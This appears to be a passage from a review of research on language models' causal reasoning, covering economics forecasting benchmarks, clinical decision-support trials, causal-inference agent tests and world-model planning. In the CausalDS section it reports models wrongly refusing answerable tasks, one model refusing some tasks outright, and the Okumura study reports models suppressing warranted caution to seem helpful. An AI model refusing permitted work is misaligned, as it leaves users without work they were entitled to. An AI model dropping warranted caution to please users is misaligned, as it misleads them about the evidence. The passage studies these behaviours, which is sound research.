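Whether an answer is intuitive may still affect accuracy when a model reasons step by step. Prompting models to reason this way raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the obvious directional questions but by only 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones. The models then got 83.8% of the counter-intuitive questions right, and the published averages imply about 97% for the obvious ones. This looks like the belief bias that Joishy and colleagues found in logic problems.

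But there are only eight counter-intuitive directional questions, so a single question that every model always got wrong would lower the score by 12.5 points, nearly the whole gap. The eight include the two hardest questions in the test, the one on daycare fines and one on American laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The models got the handgun question right 38% of the time. Its expected answer assumes that the laws increased violent crime, which Yanjie He acknowledges researchers still dispute. Economists have also argued for years over some of the other findings, such as how the Mariel boatlift, which brought many Cuban migrants to Miami in 1980, affected local wages.

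The labels for which findings are counter-intuitive are uncertain too. Yanjie He assigned them, then had three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predict the result of each policy. They were right 63% to 65% of the time, and their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When three educated people expect different results from a policy, it's hard to say which result would be counter-intuitive.

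Differences between cases account for about two thirds of the variation that remains after the statistical analysis takes intuitiveness into account, which shows that some questions are much harder than others for reasons the labels don't capture. Yanjie He also calls intuitiveness the "dominant factor" because of this figure, but the figure measures variation that intuitiveness doesn't explain.

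It is also unclear whether the test measures reasoning, since a model could remember the published results. Yanjie He argues against this because the models did no better on studies with more citations. But all 40 studies are prominent, so citation counts may be a poor guide to which ones a model has learned. GPT-5.2 could have reached 96.3% from memory. The same doubt is central to the debate over "causal parrots", and resolving it requires testing models on findings they have not seen.

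### From one setting to another

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, built from 2,595 papers that later appeared in leading economics and finance journals. It contains 10,490 findings, each with a policy or other cause, an outcome and a description of the setting. The model has to predict whether the paper reports a positive, negative or mixed effect, or no significant effect. The best of 19 models predicted about 84% of the findings correctly.

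This test is less vulnerable than CLadder to a simple classifier. A classifier that used only the words in the question scored about 47%, while the language models averaged about 68%. Memory of the papers doesn't seem to explain the difference. Commercial models could identify the paper behind 22.7% of the questions, but Lee and colleagues found no reliable link between identifying a paper and predicting its result. In a related task, commercial models were 4.7 points less accurate on papers released after their training, while open models were 1.0 point more accurate.

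That task is closer to how an adviser uses evidence. A model might be told how a higher subsidy affected the take-up of health insurance in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and then have to predict what a subsidy did on an American insurance exchange. The two studies reported the same kind of result in 291 of the 415 pairs and different kinds in the other 124. The table gives the average accuracy of the 19 models.

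| | No earlier finding | Unrelated finding | Related finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both studies agree | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| The studies differ | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models carry findings over to settings where they don't apply. The drop from 55.8% to 44.3% doesn't prove this by itself. Copying the earlier result would be right for 70% of the pairs, so a sensible adviser would give it some weight and do worse in the cases where it misleads. But we would expect a larger gain in the other cases to make up for that loss. The related finding didn't improve the models' overall accuracy, which was 75.1% without it and 74.8% with it.

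Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, did much better. It scored 90.6% over all the pairs and 80.6% on those where the studies differed, so not all current models have this weakness.

In another version, Lee and colleagues replaced the earlier study's result with a false one. Average accuracy fell below 60%, and in nearly half the cases a model's prediction depended on which false result it saw. The models had no way to know the result was false, so some influence was reasonable. Three economists each answered ten of these questions and got 23.3% right overall, compared with 50.3% for the commercial models on the same questions. On questions where the true results differed, the economists got 47.2% right and the models 36.3%. The sample is too small to show whether economists or models are better in general, but misleading evidence clearly affects people too.

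Models were worst at predicting that a policy would have no significant effect. They got 19.2% of those findings right, compared with 77.6% of the positive ones. Yanjie He's directional questions could not have shown this, since none of the policies they covered had a null result. An adviser who nearly always expects an effect could waste a great deal of money. Some of the predictions marked wrong may have been right about the policy, though, because a study with too few participants can miss a real effect, and a model may not be able to tell that from a description of the setting.

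### Experiments with no published results

A model can't recall a result released after its training ended. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) therefore looked for experiments that economists had registered in advance and reported in 2026. Six models without internet access predicted the size of each effect from the registered plans. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of the results and used only papers that came out after each model's stated cutoff.

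To compare different outcomes, Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much an outcome normally varies. The table gives the mean squared error for the 21 papers released since May 2026. Squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
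| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so someone making a decision can use the width to see which forecasts deserve less trust.

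These results are the best evidence in this area that models can predict the effects of real interventions without having seen the answers. Differences in scoring may explain some of the contrast with EconCausal's null findings. If the true effect is close to zero, a forecast of 0.03 standard deviations is very accurate, but in EconCausal a model with the same expectation might answer "positive" and be marked wrong.

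The sample is selective because most of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt's pipeline drafted had no matching result that could be put into standard deviations. Forecasts tended to be better for plans with longer descriptions, which an official with only a rough idea for a policy won't have. Much of the average error comes from a few papers that the models forecast badly, so someone who relies on these forecasts will usually be close to the truth but will occasionally miss by a lot.

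Another way to forecast an experiment's result is to have a model answer as many imaginary participants, then compare the answers of those who received the treatment with those who did not. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4 for 70 survey experiments in the United States. An earlier version of the study reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been made public before GPT-4's cutoff, but the predicted effects were systematically too large. The method may therefore help to choose the most persuasive of several messages, but it would overstate that message's effect.

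Simulated participants can also give realistic answers but the wrong treatment effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small, older models to simulate the 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers about as well as ordinary regressions did, but their errors on the effects of the messages were about 9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions. This was partly because the models linked belief to action too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, but only 0.11 among the real ones. An organisation that tested its campaign this way could easily conclude that the campaign would change behaviour when it would only change opinions.

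### Advice from a correlation

In all these tests, researchers deliberately asked about cause and effect. A manager who pastes in some figures and asks for help with a presentation may not realise that the request involves a causal question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tests how models respond in that situation. In one scenario, firms that had adopted generative AI had labour costs 15% lower on average. Those firms may have differed from the others in size or industry, so the figure doesn't show that adopting AI cuts costs.

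Okumura wrote six scenarios of this kind, each with an academic prompt that asked the model to examine the data and an advisory prompt that asked for help with a management decision. Each model answered every prompt ten times. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific reason the figures might mislead, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group. A general remark such as "please consider carefully" didn't count. In a second experiment, Okumura followed each advisory answer with the request "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

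| Model | Academic prompt | Advisory prompt | Advisory, after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The follow-up restored caution in 71.4% to 100% of the advisory answers that had lacked it, depending on the model. Okumura concludes that the models can be cautious but that a tendency to be helpful suppresses their caution.

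The models have the ability, but the two prompts differ in more than their setting. The academic prompt also asks for an examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", so both high columns come from models that had been told to think about causes. The experiment mostly shows that models discuss causal problems when someone raises them and seldom otherwise.

The kind of request may also matter. In one scenario, the advisory prompt was a question about how to judge whether to follow the example of a firm that had cut report-writing time by 40% after adopting AI. The prompt didn't mention causes, but 34 of the 40 answers were cautious. In the other five scenarios, the prompts were requests for help with carrying out or defending a plan, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. People may therefore be more likely to get the warning when they ask whether to do something than when they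 ask how to present it. This is based on a single scenario, and Okumura noticed the difference only after seeing the answers.

All six scenarios are about adopting AI, and all the prompts were in Japanese. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the models under test. Okumura scored 50 of its advisory answers without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on 90%, but didn't check the academic answers or those of the other models. The gap between the two prompts is so large that moderate errors by the judge couldn't explain it. But getting ten answers to the same prompt doesn't test ten independent situations, so we don't know how often this happens in medicine, finance or government.

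We also don't know how much the warnings would change the advice. If a model recommended adopting AI, then listed three possible confounders after the follow-up and still recommended adopting AI, its answer would count as a full recovery. Another model might advise the firm to try AI in one department and watch the costs. That advice would protect the firm better, but the model could score as incautious if it didn't explain why the figures might mislead.

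### What would another treatment have done?

Medicine seems a good place to test counterfactual advice because hospitals keep detailed records of what happened to each patient. In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a "proposer" model to challenge the decisions of a "solver" model. The proposer suggests a change to the evidence, the explanation or the treatment. A third model checks the suggestion against medical references, and the solver reconsiders its original answer.

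In one example that motivated this design, the solver had put a patient's chance of dying in hospital at 85% because the patient's blood was severely acidic. The researchers then used a prepared challenge to ask whether the cause might be a reversible metabolic problem rather than continuing shock. The solver lowered its estimate to 14%, and the patient survived. Across patients, challenges from the trained proposer improved the ranking of who would die within 24, 72 or 168 hours by 4.7 to 6.6 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

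A challenge can also lead the solver to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Han and colleagues point out that the gain in accuracy equals the share of answers corrected minus the share made wrong. On a set of difficult diagnoses, two versions of the proposer each led the solver to correct 36 errors. The version with more training examples did better only because it didn't make any correct answers wrong. The researchers also warn that an answer isn't necessarily wrong just because a plausible counterfactual changes it.

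All the medical answers in this study are facts a hospital can record: whether the patient died, how long they stayed and what illness they had. The proposer may imagine another treatment, but only to make the solver reconsider, and the study doesn't score whether the patient would have done better on it. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) simulated altered versions of COVID-19 admissions but left out alternative treatments, citing unsettled methods and the lack of a widely accepted way to evaluate the results.

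Some researchers estimate the missing outcomes instead. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a language model that learns to propose treatments by imitating doctors' past choices. A separate program, trained on how patients fared, selects among the proposals. On records of patients not used in training, the selected treatments had a higher estimated value than either the model's own proposals or the doctors' choices.

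As with the 1,000 patients in the first section, these estimates could be wrong if the doctors were also responding to something that nobody wrote down. The sepsis study used two estimation methods that can protect against some errors in the statistical models, but neither can correct for a confounder missing from the records.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models' recommendations with those of physicians on decisions such as whether a patient can manage at home or needs to be seen in person. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and superficial changes to a patient's description could alter the advice. Such changes are a useful test because the advice should stay the same if the patient's condition does, so the test requires no information about the missing outcome.

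### Does the advice change what people decide?

How much a model's advice helps or harms depends on whether people follow it. In an early forecasting study in *Royal Society Open Science*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that people predicted the results of a behavioural experiment more accurately when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4. So a model's causal judgments can improve people's own, at least when nothing depends on the outcome.

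Trials with doctors have had mixed results, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026). When 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. When 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. The second trial is more relevant here because managing a patient means choosing between actions. But a panel's scoring guide determined the scores, not patients' health. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) reports that the doctors who used GPT-4 in the management trial did no better than GPT-4 alone.

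Less experienced doctors may benefit most from a model's help. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), physicians chose treatments for stroke patients. With the model, the share of correct decisions rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. Expert specialists showed no significant improvement.

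Doctors who follow a model's advice more readily will also follow more of its bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations at 16 clinics in Kenya where a model commented on clinicians' notes. In 115 of them, the model made a harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 consultations, a risk in the clinician's first version was gone from the final notes. In 62% of consultations, the clinician changed nothing. These counts can't show whether patients were better off overall, because one serious mistake may outweigh several small improvements.

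*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Researchers assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a model's help and followed their 9,691 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had help and for 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They found no sign that the model had made care less safe. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, even a trial of this size could not establish whether the advice had helped.

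## Can agents with data or experiments find out what an action would do?

A shop owner deciding whether to offer a discount may find no published study of discounts in a similar shop, and have only sales records and perhaps the chance to run a trial. To compare the expected utility of the two options, the owner needs estimates of how likely each outcome is with and without the discount. CLadder and similar tests supply these probabilities, so they don't test whether a model can estimate them. Researchers can now test this because language models also work as agents that open data files, run code and request experiments in simulated worlds.

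### When data can answer the question

More records make an estimate more precise, but they can't make an effect identifiable if two different effects would have produced the same records. If the records include every confounder, the owner can compare cases that match on those confounders, as with the severe and mild patients in the first section. If they don't, a randomised trial can still estimate the effect.

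Sometimes the records are enough even with a hidden confounder. Suppose healthier people are more likely to take a pill and more likely to recover, but nobody recorded their health. If the pill works only by lowering blood pressure, and health affects blood pressure only through the choice to take the pill, we can work out the pill's effect in two steps. The records show how much the pill lowers blood pressure, say by 10 points. Comparing people who made the same choice about the pill then shows how much each point of reduction raises the chance of recovery, say by 2 percentage points. The pill therefore raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. Statisticians call this the front-door method.

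In other cases no analysis of the records will work. *CausalDS* (Leban and Sun, 2026) describes farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigating. A farmer irrigates only if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Permeability, which nobody has measured, also affects soil erosion. Farms with impermeable subsoil never irrigate, so the data cannot show how irrigation would affect erosion there, and the average effect across all farms is not identifiable. Comparing farms with larger and smaller subsidies can reveal the effect on farms that irrigate because of the subsidy. Extending that result to other farms requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere.

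### Estimate, give an interval or decline

CausalDS generates problems like this one, along with many that do have an answer:

1. A program draws a causal graph and writes a structural causal model for it, which the agent never sees.
2. The program uses the model to generate a table of data. In harder versions, it replaces some variables with noisy measurements and gives their true values for only a small sample.
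3. A language model writes a story that conveys the graph, and further checks compare the story with the graph.
4. The agent receives the story, the data and a question. It can run code, and it has to give the kind of answer requested, such as an estimate or a 95% interval, or decline if the effect is not identifiable.

The agents rarely misread the stories. When Leban and Sun asked twelve models to draw the graph, the models got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts.

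The overall score is a weighted sum of errors, so lower is better and 0 is perfect:

score = w₁ × (1 − pass rate) + w₂ × numerical error + w₃ × graph error

Each weight is the share of tasks under that heading, roughly 34%, 39% and 27%. The pass rate covers answers that are either right or wrong, including the decision to decline. Numerical error covers estimates and intervals. Graph error covers sets of arrows or variables, and was zero for nearly every model.

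In the first results, from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both had a pass rate of 82.4%, but Opus scored 0.278 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.561, where lower is better. Failures on the right-or-wrong tasks added about 0.06 to each score. The rest came from numerical error, which was 0.566 for Opus and 1.324 for GPT-5.5. With a weight of nearly 0.4, this error added about 0.22 to Opus's score and 0.50 to GPT-5.5's.

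Much of that gap probably comes from intervals, because the scoring heavily penalizes a narrow interval that misses the true value. The penalty for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses. If the true effect is 0.40, an interval from 0.20 to 0.50 gets a penalty of 0.30. An interval from 0.30 to 0.34 gets 0.04 + 40 × 0.06 = 2.44, about eight times as much. CausalDS then adjusts the penalty for the size of the effect and caps it at 10.

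### Results by kind of question

An updated version of the study tested twelve models three times each on the original "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and on a "hard" exam of 200 tasks with noisier data. On the realistic exam, Opus and GPT-5.5 still had almost the same pass rate, at 81.4% and 81.0%, but Opus scored 0.354 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.560. The table gives the overall scores of six models and their pass rates on interventional and counterfactual questions.

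| Model | Realistic: score | Interventional | Counterfactual | Hard: score | Interventional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.211 | 100.0% | 92.2% | 0.733 | 100.0% | 82.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.268 | 45.2% | 90.4% | 0.559 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.275 | 62.7% | 88.2% | 0.963 | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.294 | 54.8% | 74.1% | 0.627 | 84.4% | 86.2% |
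| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.354 | 57.1% | 98.0% | 1.136 | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.560 | 88.1% | 73.5% | 1.416 | 83.0% | 58.0% |

Ten of the twelve models got every right-or-wrong question about associations correct. On the realistic exam, most models did better on counterfactual questions than on interventional ones, though Pearl's hierarchy might lead us to expect the opposite. But 12 of the 21 counterfactual tasks only ask whether an effect is identifiable, while most of the right-or-wrong interventional tasks depend on recognizing that the data can't answer the question, which many models failed to do. Claude Fable 5.1 also lost marks because it refused some of the realistic tasks.

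The hard exam is a better test of counterfactual estimates because all 96 of its counterfactual tasks concern the effect itself. GPT-6 Astra correctly decided whether to decline 98.4% of the time, but it got only 71.6% of the counterfactual questions scored as right or wrong correct. Across the two exams, most of its mistakes on questions scored this way were about whether an effect was positive or negative. The models' median numerical errors on counterfactual questions ranged from 0.024 to 0.094 on the realistic exam and from 0.121 to 0.968 on the hard one.

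Two thirds of those 96 tasks involve estimating how people who received a treatment would have fared on average without it. The others involve dividing an effect into a direct part and a part that runs through another variable. Both kinds are counterfactual in Pearl's sense, but they concern averages. None involves using one person's outcome to work out what would have happened to that person, so none requires abduction from a particular result.

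### Wrong answers and wrong refusals

In the realistic exam, Opus correctly answered every question that had a right-or-wrong answer, but it also answered about 40% of the questions it should have declined. On one question about the irrigation story, it assumed linear effects, which the story doesn't state, and concluded that the subsidy was enough to identify the average effect. The open model Kimi K2.6 correctly worked out why the subsidy wasn't enough, but gave the wrong answer because its reasoning predicted that a course or dataset would expect it. As with the advice on AI adoption in the previous section, a model can identify a causal problem and still give an answer that ignores it.

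Some of these mistakes are partly disagreements about method. Economists often use subsidies and similar influences to estimate effects by adding an assumption that the graph doesn't contain. An analyst who states that assumption may be giving useful advice. In the irrigation story, though, the farmers' response depends on a threshold, so a fully linear model doesn't fit.

Models also sometimes refuse to answer when an answer is possible. Many of these wrong refusals came in front-door cases like the pill example, after the agent noticed a hidden confounder. Leban and Sun found that wrong refusals made up 41% of GPT-5.5's reasoning errors, compared with 19% across all twelve models.

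When the models did estimate an effect, they were usually too sure of the result. Across both exams, only 39% of their 95% intervals contained the true effect. This share was 79% when the agent had clean data and 29% with the noisiest measurements. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. The typical interval in this group needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true effect. In Vivalt's study of economic experiments, however, most models' 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time. A model that forecasts well from general knowledge may therefore misjudge the uncertainty in its own data analysis.

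### Holding the other factors fixed

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide what data to collect, whereas CausalDS gives every agent the same data. It uses simulated worlds in which several variables with meaningless names may affect an outcome. The agent has a budget for observing cases or running experiments, and experiments use more of it. It has to find the variables that affect the outcome directly and estimate the size of each direct effect. The study covers 13 models and 6,727 attempts, 3,802 of them in linear worlds.

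Many agents changed one variable and let the others respond. A shop with three variables shows why this can mislead. Suppose that each point of discount brings in 2 extra orders, and that each order adds 3 to profit. The discount itself costs the shop 4 per point:

- orders = 2 × discount + other causes
- profit = 3 × orders − 4 × discount + other causes

| Experiment | Change in discount | Change in orders | Change in profit |
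|---|---|---|---|
| Orders free to respond | +1 | +2 | 3 × 2 − 4 = +2 |
| Orders held fixed | +1 | 0 | −4 |

An agent that ran only the first experiment would report that discounts directly raise profit by 2, when their direct effect is to lower it by 4. If the discount cost the shop nothing, profit would rise by 6 in the first experiment, and the agent might list the discount as a direct cause of profit, although it would raise profit only through orders.

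The first experiment may still be the right one for the owner's decision. If the shop can fill the extra orders, a discount will raise profit by 2. The direct effect matters when circumstances change. For example, if the warehouse is already at full capacity, orders can't rise and the discount will lose money. So failing to hold other factors fixed is always an error in this test, but in real life, whether it is an error depends on the question being asked.

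Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of experiments in 15 worlds. It identified all the direct causes in 14 of them when the experiments held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 when those variables were free to respond. When it had to design the experiments itself, it didn't hold the other variables fixed in any of 15 attempts, even with the causal graph supplied.

### Enough data but no estimate

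If nothing is hidden, the agent can also find the direct effect without holding orders fixed, by using ordinary records in a regression that includes both the discount and the number of orders. This requires building an estimator, a calculation that turns the data into an estimate of the effect. Liu and colleagues found that in 80% of the linear attempts with stored observations, and 68% of the nonlinear ones, agents had collected enough observations but never built an estimator.

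This finding complicates the paper's main conclusion, that 94.4% of errors in linear worlds come from the design of experiments. That figure ignores what an agent could have learned from its observations. When the researchers counted the observations too, the share fell to 31.3%, and 65.0% of errors came from agents that had the evidence but did not do the analysis needed to draw an answer from it.

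The standard setup also gives agents no statistical tools, so they would have to do the regression by hand. Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the share of worlds in which the agent found exactly the right causes from 17% to 78%. An agent with the smallest budget and four basic statistical tools did even better. An agent that can run code, as in CausalDS, might therefore avoid many of these errors.

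Most of the errors that the researchers traced to a cause came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 of them. No other model made more than 134. In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes in every world. Three other models ran them only when the prompt included a five-step procedure, and they then got 87%, 73% and 40% of the worlds right. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the capability. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra supports this, but two other models that ran controlled experiments without instructions got only 60% and 53% right, which are lower scores than two of the three models that needed instructions.

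### Recovering the whole graph

A harder task is to work out how all the variables affect one another. Observations alone often can't show which of two variables affects the other. If the discount and orders rise together, the discount may bring in orders, or the owner may offer bigger discounts when orders are high. Changing the discount and watching orders can show which explanation is right.

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave agents a small sample of data on four to seven variables and a limited number of experiments. They compared the agents with PC, a classical algorithm that removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once others are taken into account. They added a simple rule for choosing experiments to determine the directions of links that PC left unsettled. F1 here combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct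 with the share of true arrows found.

| Method | F1 for arrows | Submitted arrows that were correct | True arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with experiments | 42.7% | 66.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Random graphs | 23.6% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 36.3% | 19.3% |

The two language models' arrows were correct about as often as random ones. Experiments didn't seem to help Sonnet, which scored 36.1% without them. The experiments did contain useful information, since PC's score rose from 13.6% without them to 42.7% with them.

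Deb and colleagues call their results a "benchmark audit and calibration report" and caution against broad conclusions about what language models can do, partly because random guessing scores so well. With five variables, the true graph has arrows between 6 of the 10 possible pairs, so a random graph will often contain some of them. The random score fell to 16.9% with sparser graphs. The study also used only two models, one prompt design and eight worlds at each of six difficulty levels. The simulated worlds meet the assumptions behind PC. The agents could only read the raw numbers or use a few statistical tests, whereas an agent that could write code might have run PC itself.

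### Predicting without the right mechanism

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in an imaginary laboratory with two crystals. The agent sees earlier measurements, runs experiments on one crystal, and then predicts the resonance frequency of the other, which follows the same hidden equations. It must also state the equations and causal graph it has inferred.

With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its F1 for the graph was 0.47. When it could also run experiments, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 rose to 0.80. Agents can therefore make good predictions without recovering the whole mechanism.

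That isn't surprising in this test, because the agent can see all the second crystal's other properties. It needs only the equation for frequency and can be wrong about how those properties affect one another. Similarly, a shop owner who already knows the discount and the number of orders can predict profit from the profit equation alone. But to predict what a new discount would do, the owner also has to know that discounts bring in orders. Accurate predictions about existing cases are therefore weak evidence that a model can choose the best action.

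The agents in CausaLab also tended to stop too soon. Yang and colleagues found that agents left about half their experiment budget unused in both successful and unsuccessful attempts. Unsuccessful attempts often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Making the agent check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised accuracy from 48% to 60% in worlds with four variables.

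### Hidden causes and costly trials

All four tests simplify the situation a real decision-maker faces. CausalDS has hidden confounders, but the agent can't run experiments to get around them. CausaLab sometimes adds a hidden disturbance that shifts several variables at once. In *Causal Discovery Bench* and the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, the agent can observe every variable that matters.

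Agents in *Causal Discovery Bench* already had enough data because no causes were hidden. A scripted regression on observations alone found exactly the right causes in at least 98.7% of trials. In a real shop, the owner might offer discounts mainly in slow weeks and keep no record of why. The same regression could then give a precise but wrong answer, and running a trial would be the better choice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes would bias the estimates for any variable the agent couldn't experiment on.

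Experiments in these worlds use up a budget, but they don't injure patients, drive away customers or take years to produce a result. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, the agent can even draw the same simulated individuals again with their hidden circumstances unchanged. The tests therefore don't show whether an agent would recognise that a trial is too dangerous to run, or choose a smaller one that it could stop in time.

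## Do agents plan better when they predict what each action would lead to?

When trying out actions would be too slow, expensive or dangerous, an agent can predict what each action would lead to and use those predictions to choose. Software agents built on language models increasingly do this before they click a button or run a command. The predictions come from a world model, which may be a separate system or the agent's own language model, prompted to predict what would happen next.

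### Propose, predict, score, act

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, studied a typical planner of this kind in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it on a shelf. At each turn of a full game, the planner goes through four steps:

1. Propose: the language model suggests eight actions, and the planner keeps the four most common.
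2. Predict: for each of the four, the model writes what the agent would see next.
3. Score: the model reads each action together with its prediction and rates it from 1 to 9.
4. Act: the agent takes the action with the highest score, sees what really happens and starts again.

The scores stand in for expected value. If s is the current situation, the ideal rule is to take the action a with the largest value of

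Σ P(s′ | s, do(a)) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and V(s′) is how good it would be to be in one. This is the expected-utility rule from the first section, applied one step at a time. The do() is there because confounding can make records of past actions misleading.

A wrong prediction can lead an agent to choose a worse action. In one of Chen and Chen's examples, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, is standing at a garbage can and can see the CD it needs. Without predictions, it gives taking the CD a score of 7.34 and going to the garbage can, where it already is, a score of 6.82. When it has to predict first, it writes that going to the garbage can would reveal the CD, and the score for that move rises to 7.47, higher than the score for taking the CD. The move actually does nothing in the game, and when the researchers supplied that outcome, its score fell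 to 5.04.

### Accurate predictions and wrong choices

A predictor can be accurate on average and still put two actions in the wrong order. Suppose a delivery driver has two routes, and two predictors estimate how long each would take:

| | Motorway | Back road | Average error | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual time | 50 min | 46 min | – | Back road |
| Predictor A | 47 min | 49 min | 3 min | Motorway |
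| Predictor B | 60 min | 56 min | 10 min | Back road |

Predictor B is much less accurate, but it overestimates both routes by the same amount, so it still compares them correctly. Predictor A's errors are small, but it overestimates one route and underestimates the other.

Predictor A's mistake adds only four minutes. In general, if no estimate of an action's value is off by more than e, the chosen action can't be worse than the best one by more than 2e. A low average error gives no such guarantee, because one error can still be large. A world model might get 99 of 100 predictions about a journey right, but if it is wrong about whether a bridge is open, the driver may have to turn back.

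Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how errors in a world model affect planning in a simple game. An agent on a grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state of the game. Six are relevant to the task, such as the agent's position and whether the door is open, and the other six describe irrelevant things like a colour and some wandering objects. The researchers added random errors to the predictions of a perfect world model. When only the irrelevant numbers had errors, the total error was 0.151 and the agent reached the goal 97% of the time. When the relevant numbers had errors too, the agent reached the goal only 37% of the time, although the total error was almost the same, at 0.152.

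Across 55 world models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that models with less error always did better. When only errors in the relevant numbers were counted, the correlation was −0.84. However, 48 of the 55 models had artificial errors, and the planner read only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the other numbers could not have affected the planner. Among the seven models that had learned the game from data, neither measure reliably ranked the models by success. The one with the least error in the relevant numbers reached the goal only 4% of the time.

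One of the learned models failed in a way that looks more likely to happen outside a game. It was trained on random play and had rarely seen the agent pick up the key, so it predicted that the agent would not be carrying the key afterwards. Its errors were small on average, but it predicted that every plan that went through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Which errors matter also depends on the task. When the colour determined which of two goals was safe, success fell from 97% to 82% with a model that made errors about the colour.

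Longer plans are more likely to contain at least one prediction error. *PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that shows the results of actions as video. The model simulated 75.1% of steps correctly, but got every step right in only 34.0% of plans. If each step independently had a 75.1% chance of being correct, a four-step plan would be fully correct about 32% of the time.

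A wrong prediction can also affect later decisions. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) give the example of an agent that predicts a door has opened, doesn't check, and plans as if it could walk through. They added a small model, trained on real transitions, that compares its own prediction with the agent's before each action. The success rate was 83.8%, compared with 66.8% for an agent that only replanned. These figures come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, so live models might benefit more or less.

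### What must a capable agent have learned?

Two theorems show that if an agent's habits work well enough in enough situations, they already contain a model of the world, even if the agent never explicitly predicts what each action would lead to.

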